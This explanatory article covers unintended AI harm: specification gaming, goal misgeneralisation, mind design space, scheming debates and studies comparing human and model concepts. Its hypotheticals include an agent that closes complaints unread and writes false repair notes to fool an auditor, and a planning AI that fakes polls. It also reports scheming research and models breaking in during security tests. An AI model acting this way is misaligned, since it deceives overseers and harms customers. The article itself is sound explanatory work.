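# Unintended harm from AI systems that reason differently from people

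## What does it mean for an AI system to do harm without intending to?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system does unintended harm when it hurts someone while trying to do something else. It may follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose, pursue a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended, or misjudge what a person wants. Many cases are small. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) mention a system that suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza because it had failed to recognise a joke. They also imagine a worse case, in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line until it burns out, because the agent does not know the line needs maintenance.

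People and ordinary software make mistakes like these too, but researchers are interested in the AI version because it may have a different cause. An AI system develops through a different process than a human mind, on different hardware, and is trained to do well at different things. It may therefore interpret a goal, a situation or a person in a way that no human would. The people around it tend to assume that it has understood them much as a colleague would, so they may not see the error coming.

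### Misuse, deliberate harm and unintended harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally does with an AI system, which may be working exactly as its makers designed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which people tried to use the company's Claude models maliciously. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

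An AI system does deliberate harm when it aims at damage or deceives people to get its way. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that helps to plan a new city. It settles on a single layout for every neighbourhood, then fabricates polls that show public support and hides the negative feedback it receives. The system believes that the plan is good for the residents, but the harm is still deliberate because it deceives people to get the plan adopted.

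"Intent" in these definitions means the outcome a system keeps steering towards when circumstances change. A chess program intends to win in this sense, whether or not it feels anything about winning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even the most extreme harms from AI would not require consciousness, hostility or an explicit wish to hurt anyone, because a poorly specified objective or careless deployment could be enough. They present these as possible causes and do not estimate their probability.

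*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) also defines intent without reference to consciousness. It counts a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the harm is an unexpected one. This differs slightly from the definition used here. For example, a system might predict that a customer will lose her refund if it closes her file, and close it anyway to finish a list. The repository would count that harm as intentional because the system expected it, but it is unintentional under the definition used here because the system was not aiming at it.

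Figures on how common each kind of harm is are rough. Slattery and colleagues gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted 1,480 of them by cause. They classed about 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the rest were unclear. These percentages reflect what writers on AI worry about and don't account for how often each harm happens or how bad it is. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker covers actual events. In it, the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and reports of fraud and of fake images, voices and video grew over the same period. A language model sorted those incidents, and the underlying reports are voluntary, so the trend is only indicative. The number of accidents could also have risen while misuse made up a growing share of incidents.

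Expert surveys do not cleanly separate unintended harm from other kinds either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. That category includes misuse, systems with the wrong goals and failures that no one intended, so it is unclear how much of the estimate reflects concern about accidents.

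### How developers make a language model

Most of these systems today are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between them has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. The network's way of turning input into output comes from these adjustments, not from rules that someone wrote.

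Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a huge amount of mostly human-written text from the internet, filter it, and train the network to predict it piece by piece. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, but nothing in its training so far has favoured helpful answers over unhelpful ones.

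In later stages, developers may first train the model on examples chosen for a particular purpose. Reinforcement learning follows, in which behaviour that earns a higher score, called the reward, becomes more likely. The reward comes from two main sources. One is human approval, where people judge the model's answers and the reward favours the kind they prefer. The other is a check a computer can run, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests.

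Human raters and automatic tests can both reward the wrong thing. Raters can approve of an answer because it flatters them. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model commented on arguments after the user had said whether they liked them, and its verdict agreed with the user's 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that human raters had rewarded answers that matched the raters' own views. Automatic tests reward any output that passes, even if it isn't what the developers wanted.

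Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the benefit with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately answered "a sugar cube". A model that wrote out its reasoning checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose the coffee bean. People can inspect the written steps, but these do not always include everything that influences the answer.

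An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a company's email system, and to software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. The user gives it a goal in ordinary language and may not check on it for hours. This matters for unintended harm because the people in charge have less opportunity to step in before a mistake takes effect. If a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can ignore the bad answer, but an agent may already have sent emails based on its misunderstanding.

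### Structural differences

A structural difference is a difference in how a system processes information and in what shaped it. Two people who disagree about politics still have the same kind of brain, and both grew up among other people. A language model and a person differ structurally in at least four ways.

An AI model runs on chips that do simple arithmetic very fast, and engineers can copy a finished model exactly, as often as they like, while a brain is a living organ in one body. Models also learn through small changes to their weights over billions or trillions of examples, mostly before anybody uses them. A child learns from far less material, by handling things and dealing with people.

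Models also differ from people in what learning pushes them towards. A model is trained first to predict text accurately and then to get reward. Hunger, fear and attachment to other people have no obvious counterpart in these training objectives.

The last difference is in internal representations, the patterns of activity a system uses to encode a thing or concept. In an image-processing network, the first layers may pick out edges and later layers may combine them into faces. The network learns these features during training, without an engineer choosing them. A model's representation of "a satisfied customer" may not cover the same cases as a person's.

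Writers on AI call the set of all possible ways to build a mind "mind design space", and human minds occupy a small part of it. A system from elsewhere in that space can still behave in familiar ways. A pocket calculator works nothing like a schoolchild but gets the same answers, and pretraining on human writing makes language models talk more like people. A structural difference causes harm only if it leads to a wrong goal or a misinterpretation.

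### Three routes from difference to harm

Suppose the manager of a kitchen appliance company puts an AI agent in charge of the complaints inbox and tells it to have no open complaints by Friday. The manager wants the customers' problems solved and assumes this is obvious.

An AI system can do harm without intending to when its goal is badly stated. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to make sure there are no open complaints by Friday, and on Thursday night the agent closes every complaint unread. The agent has done what the manager asked, but the number of open complaints was only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager wanted. Scoring well on a stated goal in a way its author did not want is called specification gaming. When this arises in training because the reward doesn't fully capture what its designers want, researchers call it reward hacking. A human clerk could do the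 same thing, but most would know it was a trick and expect to get in trouble for it.

**A goal learned badly.** Now suppose the manager writes a better instruction, which tells the agent to read each complaint, solve the problem, and only then close the file. The agent solves the easy complaints but closes the hard ones without solving them. Its developers had trained it on practice inboxes and correctly rewarded it only when it solved the customer's problem. But in those inboxes, solving the problem was the only way to close a file. Trying to solve problems and trying to shorten the queue earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the first. The firm's real software has a button that closes any file, so the agent can now shorten the queue without solving the problems.

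Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal in new ones. A tired clerk may want a short queue so they can go home. A system that pursues short queues for their own sake, whatever happens to the customers, has something close to what some writers call alien motives, which are drives that produce good behaviour in training but correspond to nothing a human would want.

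In the last version, the agent has the right goal and reads every message, but it misreads a customer. Her oven has failed three times, and she writes back, "Thank you for your prompt reply. I am sure you did everything you could." The agent records her as satisfied, but she is furious and buys her next oven from another company.

A second customer complains that the firm cancelled her warranty by mistake. The warranty cost £50 and covered a one-in-ten chance of a £300 repair. The agent calculates the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Going without cover costs her £30 on average, so the agent concludes that a £50 refund leaves her £20 better off. It closes the complaint as settled in her favour, although she had paid the extra £20 so that she wouldn't have to think about repairs.

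In both cases, the agent is wrong about what researchers call the planner, the process that turns what a person wants into what the person does, including that process's biases and limits. Good manners affect how the first customer expresses anger, and the second customer gives extra weight to an unpleasant surprise. Inferring what people want from what they do is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in that field also use "reward" for people, to mean a number that expresses how much a person wants an outcome. An agent that misunderstands the planner will also misjudge what the person wants, however carefully it observes them.

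A clearer instruction would have prevented the mass closing on Thursday night, but it would not fix an agent that had learned to shorten queues or one that cannot tell whether someone is content or just being polite.

### Where the boundaries blur

Sources classify unintended harm from AI in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts harm by who bears the main responsibility. It classes harm as misalignment when people had good intentions but the system pursued a different goal, and it warns that many real cases mix several causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader category, "malfunctions", which covers everything from invented facts to a system that escapes human control.

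Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and say it has made a mistake if it did not know it would cause harm. They use "knowingly" unusually broadly, to cover any reason for the harm that is present in the system or its training, even one that the model cannot put into words and that only a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, could detect. If a system tells a joke about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral, that is a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral.

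Under this scheme, the agent that closes files without reading them, the agent that learned to value short queues, and the city planner that faked its polls are all misaligned. The agent that missed the customer's anger probably just made a mistake, like the system that recommended glue.

The classification affects what developers work on. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because they think testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They think severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in military uses and in research that could yield a dangerous technology, but they leave out those cases too. Their argument depends on AI mistakes being like human mistakes, and a structural difference between AI systems and people is a reason to doubt that. Copies of one model may all misread the same kind of customer,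 whereas human clerks would misread different ones. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that failures may become correlated across institutions that depend on shared models.

Unintended harm can also lead to deliberate harm. The agent that prefers short queues might find that a weekly audit reopens the files it has closed, and start adding notes that describe repairs that never took place. The damage to customers may still be a by-product, but the agent is now deceiving the auditor on purpose. Shah and colleagues expect the most dangerous systems to arise in roughly this way, from a combination of a flawed reward, a badly learned goal and skill at planning.

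It can be very hard to tell from the outside which kind of harm has occurred. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed several break-ins by its models during security tests largely to the models' mistaken belief, stated in their written reasoning, that the targets were simulated. Weeks later it withdrew that account and called the behaviour misaligned.

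## Why might an artificial mind be unlike a human one?

People who argue that an AI system could turn out very unlike a person usually picture the space of possible mind designs as a map, on which similar minds sit close together and humans fill one small spot. An AI system could fall outside that spot, so people cannot assume it will see a situation as they do or want what they want.

The idea of a space of possible minds goes back to 1984, when the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, credits Sloman with the phrase and takes the space to include the animals that have lived on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI system that anyone might build.

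Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) recounts Sloman's plan for comparing systems. Sloman rejected a simple division between things with minds and things without, and he thought the space of minds had too many gaps to form a smooth scale from simple to complex. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, then explain it by their "virtual machines", the computing processes inside them that can be described without mentioning hardware. His list of properties to compare includes whether a system does one thing at a time or several, whether it can model other agents or put off a goal, and whether it has motives about its own motives. The list does not predict where AI will fall.

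### A small spot on a large map

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) draws humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. Around the dot is a region of transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than us but would still be people in a sense we recognise, and beyond that is a region of whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map holds minds stranger than any of these, including many possible AI systems. The map is part of a larger space of optimisation processes, which steer towards some kind of outcome. Natural selection is one such process, and it builds complicated animals without having a mind.

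On this view, "What will AIs do?" is a bad question, because "AI" covers nearly every possible mind that isn't human. Yudkowsky compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explains that human minds seem so varied to us because we judge difference by the range of people we know. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities. But if their brains lay side by side, an observer might not be able to tell whose was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers and the same types of neuron. Bostrom concedes that a difference that looks small can still matter a great deal to how a brain works.

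Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tries to prove that the space of possible minds is infinite. He treats a mind as a program that behaves intelligently once it has a body or an environment to act in. Any program is a string of ones and zeros, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. He then imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N+1, and so on forever. By this argument, the 100 billion or so humans who have ever existed make up a vanishingly small part of the space.

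Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many possible minds uses minds that differ only in their favourite number. If he had started with a simulated human, the same method would have produced infinitely many minds that were human in every other way. An infinite space of minds can have very little variety, so the proof doesn't show how strange a typical mind is.

### Why people resemble one another

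Humans are alike partly because of how they reproduce. A complex trait, such as an eye or the brain circuits for recognising a face, needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles two parents' genes in every child. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that a complex trait could not survive this shuffling if people carried very different genes for it, because hardly anyone would end up with the full set.

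In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) calculates how often a trait that depends on several genes would appear in a population. Suppose a trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an animal has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. In general, the chance is p^n, where p is the share of the population carrying each gene and n is the number of genes. For even half the population to have a working ten-gene trait, about 93% would need to carry each gene.

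A gene that helps only in combination with other genes does little for the animals that carry it while those other genes are rare, so it doesn't spread. Complex traits therefore have to build up one gene at a time. Gene A spreads to nearly the whole species because it is useful by itself, and then gene B, which is useful only alongside A, can spread too. By the time the trait is elaborate, almost every member of the species has it. Robins, for example, may differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

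Tooby and Cosmides note that human stomachs vary in size and shape but share a basic design. They expect the same of human minds, with most inherited differences in personality being differences of degree, or side effects of something else, within machinery that everyone has. Yudkowsky adds that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

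Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, says that complex traits are "necessarily" universal in a sexually reproducing species, except for differences between the sexes. Some of his readers objected that this is too strong. A gene B that depends on gene A can spread when only 20% of the population carries A, as long as B does no harm without A. The selection pressure on B is then a fifth as strong. Other genes, including some that protect against disease, are an advantage only while they are rare, so they never reach everybody. People may therefore have more lasting variety than Yudkowsky allows, though they are still broadly alike.

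A new AI design doesn't have to be compatible with a population of older ones, so two AI systems can differ fundamentally. Tooby and Cosmides note that when engineers make a major change to a car or a computer, they usually change the connected parts at the same time.

That removes one reason to expect AI systems to be alike, but there may be others. Developers copy each other, and most current language models use the same kind of network, called a transformer, and learn from much of the same text. These models may therefore closely resemble one another, whether or not they resemble people.

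### "All minds" and "some mind"

The size of the space matters most for claims about all minds or about at least one mind. Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about two to the trillionth power. A claim that all of them do X has that many chances to be false, because one counterexample defeats it, and a claim that at least one does X has that many chances to be true, because one example establishes it. Arbital's reference article *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs.

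The manager of the appliance company in the earlier example assumed, without noticing, that any mind clever enough to run a complaints inbox would see that the point was to solve people's problems. Describing one capable agent that doesn't work this way is enough to refute that assumption. Bostrom offers several extreme examples, such as an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. He argues that almost any goal could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

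But the huge number of possible designs shows less than it seems to. Some claims about all minds may have no chance of being false, because no number of designs will produce a mind that does something logically impossible. We also can't expect someone to build a mind just because it is possible. For example, there could be a mind exactly like your neighbour's except that it loves train timetables.

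The same logic also favours safety. Arbital points out that even if most minds have some property we dislike, an unusual design may still lack it. The claim that no AI system could be safe is also a claim about all minds, so it needs as much support as any other such claim.

### Why people expect human motives

People often generalize about all minds from their own. Yudkowsky traces this to evolution. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, so they could predict what one would do by imagining themselves in its place. The habit still works well on people, but we apply it just as easily to things that aren't people.

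Bostrom's everyday examples of attributing human thoughts to machines are complaints that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate, or that a car didn't want to start. To show how people also assume that other creatures share human motives, he borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to find a human woman attractive. Yudkowsky thinks the artist probably never considered what the insect wanted, but saw attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, and assumed that any creature would respond to it.

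People can repeat the mistake even after it is pointed out. Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that the alien would soon notice that human skin is much softer than a shell, and would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The artist has again assumed a human preference, this time in the alien's reasons for changing itself.

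Yudkowsky also cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996). Participants firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to many things at once. Yet when they retold stories in which God rescues people, or answered questions about them, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though significantly less often. The experiment tested how people remember and retell stories, not how they predict a real machine's behaviour, but it suggests that knowing an AI is different is not enough to stop people picturing it as a person.

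Bostrom argues that an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and if it were social, it might resent cheats or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. He also argues that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like calculating the digits of pi, than one with human values. He was writing in 2012 and imagining designers who specify a goal directly. Developers of language models first train them on human writing, which makes the comparison less clear.

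### What shaped animals and what shaped language models

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes the space of intelligences as large, with animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud within it. He applies this idea to systems people use by comparing the pressures that produced animals with those that produce language models.

| | Animals | Language models |
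|---|---|---|
| Main pressure | Staying alive and reproducing in a dangerous physical world | Predicting human-written text |
| Pressure from others | Bonds, alliances, rivals and the need to read other minds | Approval from users, and company tests of which version people use more |
| Learning to solve problems | Curiosity, play and exploration | Reinforcement learning on sets of tasks |
| Result of failing at one task | Possibly death | No threat to survival |

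Karpathy expects language models to differ from animals because different pressures shaped them. Natural selection gave animals strong drives for power, status and reproduction, along with ready-made responses such as fear and disgust. A language model is fundamentally an imitator of text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to guess what kind of task it faces and how to collect the reward, and tests on users push it towards flattery. Karpathy also expects its abilities to be more uneven than an animal's, because an animal that fails badly at anything important may die. His example is a model that cannot count the letter r in "strawberry".

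Karpathy mentions differences in hardware and learning, but he thinks the pressures matter most because they determine where the systems end up in the long run.

Karpathy's short essay reports no measurements, but parts of it fit other evidence. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, a model sided with the user's stated opinion, as one would expect if approval had shaped it. The comparison is less helpful for fear or ambition. To predict what a frightened person will write next, a model has to learn how fear shows up in writing, so it can produce frightened-sounding text without ever having been in danger. Karpathy similarly concedes that the picture is "muddled", since language models grew out of things that humans made.

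### Does counting possible minds tell us anything?

Predicting which minds developers will build requires both a map of possible minds and a probability for each region of it. Those probabilities depend on the building method. Yampolskiy lists the distribution of minds across the space among the open questions for a new field he would like to call intellectology.

Even if nearly all possible minds are strange, it does not follow that an AI system will probably be strange, because some kinds of mind may be more likely to be built than others. We can infer that a lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that nearly all tickets do, but only because every ticket has the same chance of winning.

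Researchers have debated this step mainly in connection with scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argued that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme and still earn high reward, while earning high reward without scheming would require fairly specific goals. On this argument, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

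Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply to the counting argument with a parody. Suppose a network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The training set in the experiment they describe had just 992 sums, and nearly all the assignments that get those right get nearly all other sums wrong. By the counting argument, the network should therefore memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but such networks do learn to add numbers that were not in the training set.

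Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent nonsense answers that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. The researchers deliberately trained networks to behave this way, and the networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Many of them had weights close to those of a good network. Ordinary training instead produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

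Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, under which we give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show why the idea of a "random mind" is ambiguous. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. "Random" has no meaning here until someone chooses a method. Choosing at random among programs, network weights or goals would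 likewise give different mixtures of minds.

Critics replied to Belrose and Pope that their parody counts the wrong thing. Training adjusts a network's weights, and many more settings of the weights produce a simple rule, like addition, than produce any particular jumble of answers. Counting these settings, or giving simpler rules more probability, correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. A defender of the counting argument in the same exchange said that every reasonable method of assigning probability that he could think of still gave only a small share to the goals people would want.

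Another participant asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image recognition or helpful chatbots, which also depend on a network extending its training in the way people intended. He pointed to an experiment in which a game-playing system learned to run to the right instead of learning to collect a coin, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. The reply was that a scheming system would be different because it would give the right answers in training whatever its real goal was, so success in training would reveal little about that goal.

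That answer limits what the addition experiment can prove. New sums are much like old ones, so a network that gets them right may still behave unexpectedly in a situation unlike anything in its training. Belrose and Pope do cite John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test looks fairly different. This is good evidence about skill, but weaker evidence about how a system will behave if it knows when it is being tested and has reasons to act differently. The 0.1% figure therefore seems overconfident, although the objection to raw counting holds.

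In the comments on the 2026 post, the two sides came closer than the titles suggest. The post's author argued by analogy that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. His opponent thought a random superintelligent network would have almost no chance of being friendly. But he also thought that starting from a network trained on human text might raise the chance to around 20%, and that later training might raise it to perhaps 50%. He made these numbers up as an illustration, but they show that he attributed nearly all of the increase to training.

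### Starting from human text

Pretraining on human writing gives a language model a starting point that depends on human concepts, so developers aren't choosing at random from all possible minds. To predict a sentence about a broken oven or a refund, the model has to track something about ovens and refunds. Bostrom listed "inheritance" as one way to predict what an artificial mind would be like, but he meant a detailed digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep that person's motives. A language model inherits much less, because it learns from writing, and people leave out a lot that they think is obvious.

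A language model learns from the writing of many people. Karpathy says it can imitate any region of its training data, so it starts out able to write like many of them without particularly resembling any one. Later training then rewards some behaviour that human writers never had in common.

How similar a model is to a person depends on what one compares. Yudkowsky argues that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He cites ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has hardly changed in two billion years.

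In the comments under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called the argument from ATP synthase invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that life uses the same blocks to make very different things. By the same reasoning, one could note that every English document contains the word "the" and conclude that two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was talking about how evolution locks parts in place, which doesn't happen to AI designs. That reasonably explains why organisms share parts, but it doesn't answer Goetz's point that sharing a part doesn't make two things alike overall.

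His objection matters for language models. A language model is chemically much less like a person than a petunia is, but it is fairly close to us in conversation and can discuss *Hamlet*. Neither comparison shows whether the model's internal representations are like ours, so researchers have to measure them to find out.

The argument from mind design space is a good reason to reject the claim that an AI system must understand what we meant because any intelligent being would. It is not a comparably good reason to think the system will be alien. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares made that stronger prediction in 2025, at least as critics summarise it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but supporting it would take evidence about training methods, which the argument doesn't provide. Bostrom cautions that a mind with bizarre goals may still be predictable, since its designers may know what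 goal they gave it, and some aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal.

The warning not to assume that artificial minds are like human ones is weaker than a prediction that they will be strange, but it has practical consequences. The manager with the complaints inbox would learn more by testing the agent on a few hundred old complaints, including some polite ones from furious customers, than by asking what any sensible mind would do with the inbox.

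## Do today's models process the world differently from people?

A model can reach the same answer as a person in a different way, so researchers have to compare how the two reach their answers. The evidence so far is mixed. Current models sort the world into much the same broad categories as people do, which the wide range of possible minds gave no reason to expect. But they give weight to different features, and they sometimes use methods that nobody taught them or fail where no person would.

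### Finding the odd one out

Many of these comparisons use a game in which the player sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, most people would probably pick the fire engine. Someone who picks the banana is probably judging by colour. Researchers can learn very little from one answer, but they can see which properties people use by collecting millions.

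Psychologists have played this game with a database of 1,854 everyday objects called THINGS. The objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to ask about, so they collected about 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. The model gives every object a score on several dozen dimensions. No score is negative and most are close to zero. To find how alike two objects are, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. If S(i,j) is the likeness of objects i and j, the chance that a player keeps i and j together and throws out k is

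e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strawberry scores 2 for food and 1 for redness, a banana scores 2 and 0, and a fire engine scores 0 and 1. This gives a likeness of 4 for the two fruits, 1 for the two red things and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The formula then predicts that about 94% of players will throw out the fire engine. A computer adjusts all the scores until the predictions fit the real answers as well as possible. Nobody tells the computer what the dimensions mean, so researchers label each one, for example as "animal-related", by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

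Researchers can then put an AI model through the same game to get a second set of dimensions. The more similarly a human dimension and a model dimension rank the objects, the higher their correlation, r, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

### What people and models go by

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested two AI models on the 4.7 million triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 received a written description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The study found 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 for people. At a lenient threshold of r above 0.2, people and both models shared 38 dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. At a threshold of 0.4, ChatGPT had 31 dimensions that matched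 a human one and Gemini had 42.

People had separate dimensions for white, red and black, and for shapes such as tubes and grids, that had no match in the models. The models had narrow categories that people lacked, such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell a vegetable from a nut, but probably group both under food. People also drew on more dimensions at once. Explaining nearly all of what the scores could predict took seven to 13 dimensions per object for people, and three to eight for ChatGPT.

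ChatGPT was insensitive to colour partly because it was given only dictionary-style definitions, and a definition of a fire engine may not mention that it is red. Du and colleagues accept that fuller descriptions would have brought it closer to people. Gemini was given the pictures and came closer on shape, but it still had no dimension for red or black.

Mahner and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a difference in the opposite direction when they applied the method to VGG-16, an older network that recognises objects in photographs. Its similarity judgements correlated with people's at r = 0.55, but they depended more on what things look like, while people's depended more on what things are. A language model relied on meaning even more than people do, so AI systems don't seem to share one way of sorting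 objects.

Differences in training probably explain much of this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how closely it matched human judgements, while its training data and objective had much larger effects. This fits Karpathy's view that the pressures on a system matter more than its hardware.

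Brain scans give some support to the view that models process the world as people do. Du and colleagues used each set of dimensions to predict which pictures would produce similar brain activity in volunteers. In one analysis, Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones and ChatGPT's about 60%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise reports that concepts learned from text alone predict human judgements and correspond to brain activity. But the versions of Gemini and ChatGPT that Du and colleagues compared are several generations old, and their small trial of GPT-4, on 2,171 triplets, still found notable differences from people.

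### Teaching a model to sort as people do

If a model makes some of its mistakes because of how it sorts objects, making it sort them more as people do should make it more reliable. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), later published in *Nature*. They first asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of triplet and scored a range of vision models by how often each model agreed with the majority.

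| Kind of triplet | Models before training | Models after training | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Similar things within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, most of the models were good at telling where a category ends. They were worst at relating categories that look different but belong together, such as dogs and fish, which are both animals. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit, apparently because of shared textures, colours and backgrounds.

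To correct this, the researchers adjusted one large vision model, the teacher, until its similarity judgements matched human answers from THINGS. They used the teacher to label a much larger set of triplets, then trained the other models to reproduce its judgements. Afterwards, the models' representations of lizards were close to those of other animals. On the broadest triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to respond also rose, from between 0 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

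The models also got better at other tasks. Their accuracy at recognising a category from one labelled example rose in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy also rose on all four tests in which the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that models tend to get wrong and people get right, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is fairly good evidence that representing things differently from people had practical drawbacks, at least in vision models. It is weaker evidence about the most capable systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the triplets as the better vision models did before retraining, and well below the retrained ones, but the study did not include a retrained Gemini. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that people differ across cultures and make mistakes, so a perfect match with human judgement may not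 be desirable.

### Are models converging on one picture of the world?

Some researchers expect the differences to shrink without any such training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks grow and train on more varied data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by its shadows, much as a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are two shadows of the same thing. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks, so models that can do many tasks should end up with similar ones.

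To test whether models converge on similar representations, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled each other more. If the best representation is the accurate one, brains should be converging on it too, and Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks increasingly match brain activity. They concede that different senses carry different information, since touch can convey a shape but not its colour.

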